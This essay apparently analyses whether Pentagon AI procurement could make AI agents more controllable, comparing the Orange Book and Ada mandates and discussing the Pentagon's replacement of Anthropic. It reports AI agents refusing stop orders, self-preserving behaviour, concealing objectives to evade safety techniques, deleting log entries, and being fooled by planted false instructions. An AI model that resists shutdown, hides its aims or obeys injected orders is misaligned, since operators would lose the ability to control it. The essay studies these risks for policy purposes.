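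Under that division, the Pentagon has the most influence over the software least like the agents in takeover scenarios. An agent that runs a supply network might make long-term plans, but a missile's guidance program does not. That division has also shifted since 1997, when the National Research Council counted battle management as warfighting software. Claude, a commercial model, has since helped Maven's users identify points of interest in the war with Iran.

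### The Orange Book

The Pentagon has tried before to make commercial suppliers build what it needed. In 1970 the Air Force's transport command wanted to keep details of secret missions on a computer that people without security clearances also used. Ordinary systems could not reliably keep those users from seeing the secret data. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), the Air Force first tried to fund a secure operating system, but the funding collapsed by 1976. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving.

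The Pentagon then decided to set security criteria for commercial products and evaluate the products against them. It published the criteria in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. They ranked products from D, the lowest class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

At C2, users decided who else could read their files, and the system kept an audit record. From B1 up, the system also had to enforce security labels. A program handling Top Secret data could not write it into a file that someone with only Secret clearance could read, even if the user wanted to share it. A1 also required formal verification of the design. Officials expected suppliers to reach C2 quickly, move on to B1, and then build the more secure systems that the Pentagon really wanted.

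By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed security evaluation at B2 or above, and three products had passed at B1. Digital Equipment, then a leading computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation that year because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers but gave it to a security consultancy rather than continue selling it.

Suppliers also found the evaluations unpredictable. A draft had named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2, but evaluators gave it only C1. People at the time blamed the lower rating on the lack of a safeguard to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought such a safeguard would slow the product too much. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria did not clearly require for the lower classes. Suppliers hired people to write these documents but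 did not use the documents to guide their own developers.

The government lowered its ambitions with a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". This worked better because suppliers could usually get their standard products through C2 evaluation. They completed 17 evaluations at all levels in 1994, up from four in 1990.

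Commercial customers had no use for the security labels, and even government demand for the higher classes was weak. In one Navy experiment, a message system that enforced such labels was almost unusable. In the late 1990s, people looking for security flaws found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. An international scheme replaced the Orange Book in 1999, and in 2014 its American branch stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems because it judged them not worth the cost.

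Lipner, who reviewed the original criteria and later worked at Microsoft, concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how suppliers built their products. The features required for C2 are now common, but he is unsure whether suppliers would have added them anyway.

An AI buyer could face the same problem. Suppliers might readily add logs and an external off switch to a standard product, much as they met C2. Producing evidence that an agent would accept shutdown on a month-long mission would cost far more, and few other customers might want it. A certificate could also reflect a company's paperwork and reveal little about how its agent behaves in service.

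### Ada

The programming language Ada was a more direct attempt to control how companies built software. By one estimate, the Pentagon's systems used at least 450 languages and dialects in the 1970s, which made them expensive to maintain. The Pentagon designed Ada to replace most of them and to encourage more reliable software. In 1983 it required Ada for new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of the software it bought or developed.

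Projects could apply for a waiver, but many ignored the rule instead. The National Research Council heard of only 31 waivers since 1992, although most mission-critical code was in other languages. As of 1994, Ada accounted for about a third of such code written in general-purpose languages, and C for 22%, even though C had never been on the Pentagon's approved list. Some project managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so they used Ada even where it made little economic sense.

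Outside the armed forces, Ada did well mainly in fields with similar needs, such as aviation and medical instruments. One study put its share of computer applications in the United States at only 2%. The software that translates Ada into instructions for a computer was at first slow, unreliable and expensive. Commercial components often worked with C months or years before they worked with Ada. Programmers also worried that specialising in Ada would limit their careers, and Keller, a trade journalist, reported that engineers had resisted the mandate on principle.

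Ada's reach was limited mainly because commercial demand for software grew so quickly that it outstripped military demand, which had not fallen. In 1997 the National Research Council recommended requiring Ada only for warfighting software, with about $15 million a year to support it, and dropping the requirement where commercial software was strong. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, went further and ended the whole mandate on 29 April. In his memorandum, reproduced in *Paige memo on USDoD Ada usage* (Garlington, 1997), he told projects to consider Ada but no longer required a waiver to use another language.

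The Pentagon had nearly 50 million lines of Ada in weapons and command systems, and the National Research Council thought the rule requiring it had probably helped there. But neither Ada nor the Orange Book's higher security classes offered most commercial customers something they wanted. Controllable AI may be different, because ordinary companies also need to be able to stop an agent that is deleting their records.

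### Research, tests and clearances

The Pentagon could have more influence before a product reaches the market. Lipner notes that ARPA, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, was a primary funder of early work on time-sharing, which lets many people use a computer at once. Companies later sold time-sharing systems commercially. If an agency funded the development of a cheap way to make agents accept verified stop orders, AI companies might adopt it even if no purchasing rule required it.

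NSPM-11 calls for research on controllability but doesn't specify an amount, and the funding depends on Congress. Money spent on research can be more effective than the same amount spent on purchasing, because one successful method could improve many companies' models. But a university team can't easily study problems that appear only in the largest models unless a developer gives it access.

Shared test methods could also help. If the government published the standard methods that NSPM-11 requires, a bank could ask an AI supplier for the same test results that the Navy requests. Companies might then train their models to pass those particular tests. Keeping some details secret could reduce that risk, but it would make the methods less useful to commercial buyers.

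In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies, including controllability, into contract requirements, and advises suppliers to follow these closely. The Orange Book's history suggests that the details will matter more than the word "controllable". If a contract only repeats the memorandum's definition, without giving engineers a target such as 30,000 stop orders with no refusals, it may produce little except documents.

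The memorandum also calls for voluntary partnerships with AI companies. Agencies may help companies vet staff, run joint exercises in which experts attack the companies' systems, and do security research that companies cannot do alone. The partnerships are mainly meant to protect models from theft and copying, but they could also help with control. If a Navy agent deleted entries from a secret log, a company engineer with a security clearance could examine the log and retrain the model, while one without a clearance would have to work from a vague description.

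### What did the replacement of Anthropic reward?

By mid-June, less than four months after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models and would no longer depend on one provider, according to Fortune (2026). MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were taking over on classified networks. Emil Michael, whose memorandum had made the case against Anthropic, said the switch caused minimal disruption.

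A buyer that can replace its supplier this fast has bargaining power. If several companies offer similar models, the Pentagon could give each of them the same shutdown tests and choose the best. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to turn one model off, though each model would have to be tested separately.

The Pentagon used this power to reject limits Anthropic had placed on Claude's use. Judge Rita Lin found that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. The company lost military work partly because it insisted on a limit that it justified by citing its models' unreliability. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon cares more about whether they accept its terms than about their warnings.

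A defender of the Pentagon can reply that it was seeking control, because it did not want a supplier to decide how it used its own systems. That aim is reasonable, but a supplier can accept "all lawful uses" and still deliver a model that does not stop when an operator tells it to.

The switch may have made little difference to how reliably the models obey stop orders. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always obeyed genuine stop orders that they could verify. But the OpenAI and Google models were easier than Claude to fool with planted orders, a weakness an enemy could exploit. The Pentagon may use other versions of these models, and it has not published its own comparison.

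The episode also showed that a company can refuse the Pentagon and still prosper. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion after the ban. Its growth slowed and it made an operating loss, but higher costs contributed to the loss, so neither result shows that losing Pentagon work did serious damage.

### Do commercial customers want the same control?

A bank wants an agent to stop making payments when a manager cancels them, and a hospital needs to know which agent changed a patient's record. These customers spend much more on AI than the Pentagon does. If they would reject any agent that ignored 1 in 1,000 stop orders, a military contract with the same limit would not change what developers build. A military limit of 1 in 100,000 could, but only if the Pentagon could test for it and suppliers thought the contract worth the effort.

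AI companies also have their own financial reasons to prevent their systems from causing harm. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that AI systems could act harmfully through "self-preserving behaviors" and that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, which gives investors a reason to want the company to prevent one.

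That incentive has a limit, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If an accident would cost $10 trillion but bankruptcy would cost shareholders only $1 trillion, they have reason to spend on preventing it as if it would cost $1 trillion. A government is accountable for more of the harm to its citizens and could demand stronger safeguards than shareholders would. It would probably do so more effectively through a rule for every developer than through its own purchases.

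Commercial customers also want agents that work for days without supervision, but most will not pay to study refusals to stop that they have never seen. Armed forces have a stronger reason to test for rare failures, because an enemy will look for conditions that trigger them. An agent that obeys a bank's stop orders for years might fail the first time a hostile intelligence service plants false instructions in its files. Military money is most likely to improve control by paying for tests and defences against such attacks, especially if the government shares this work with commercial developers.
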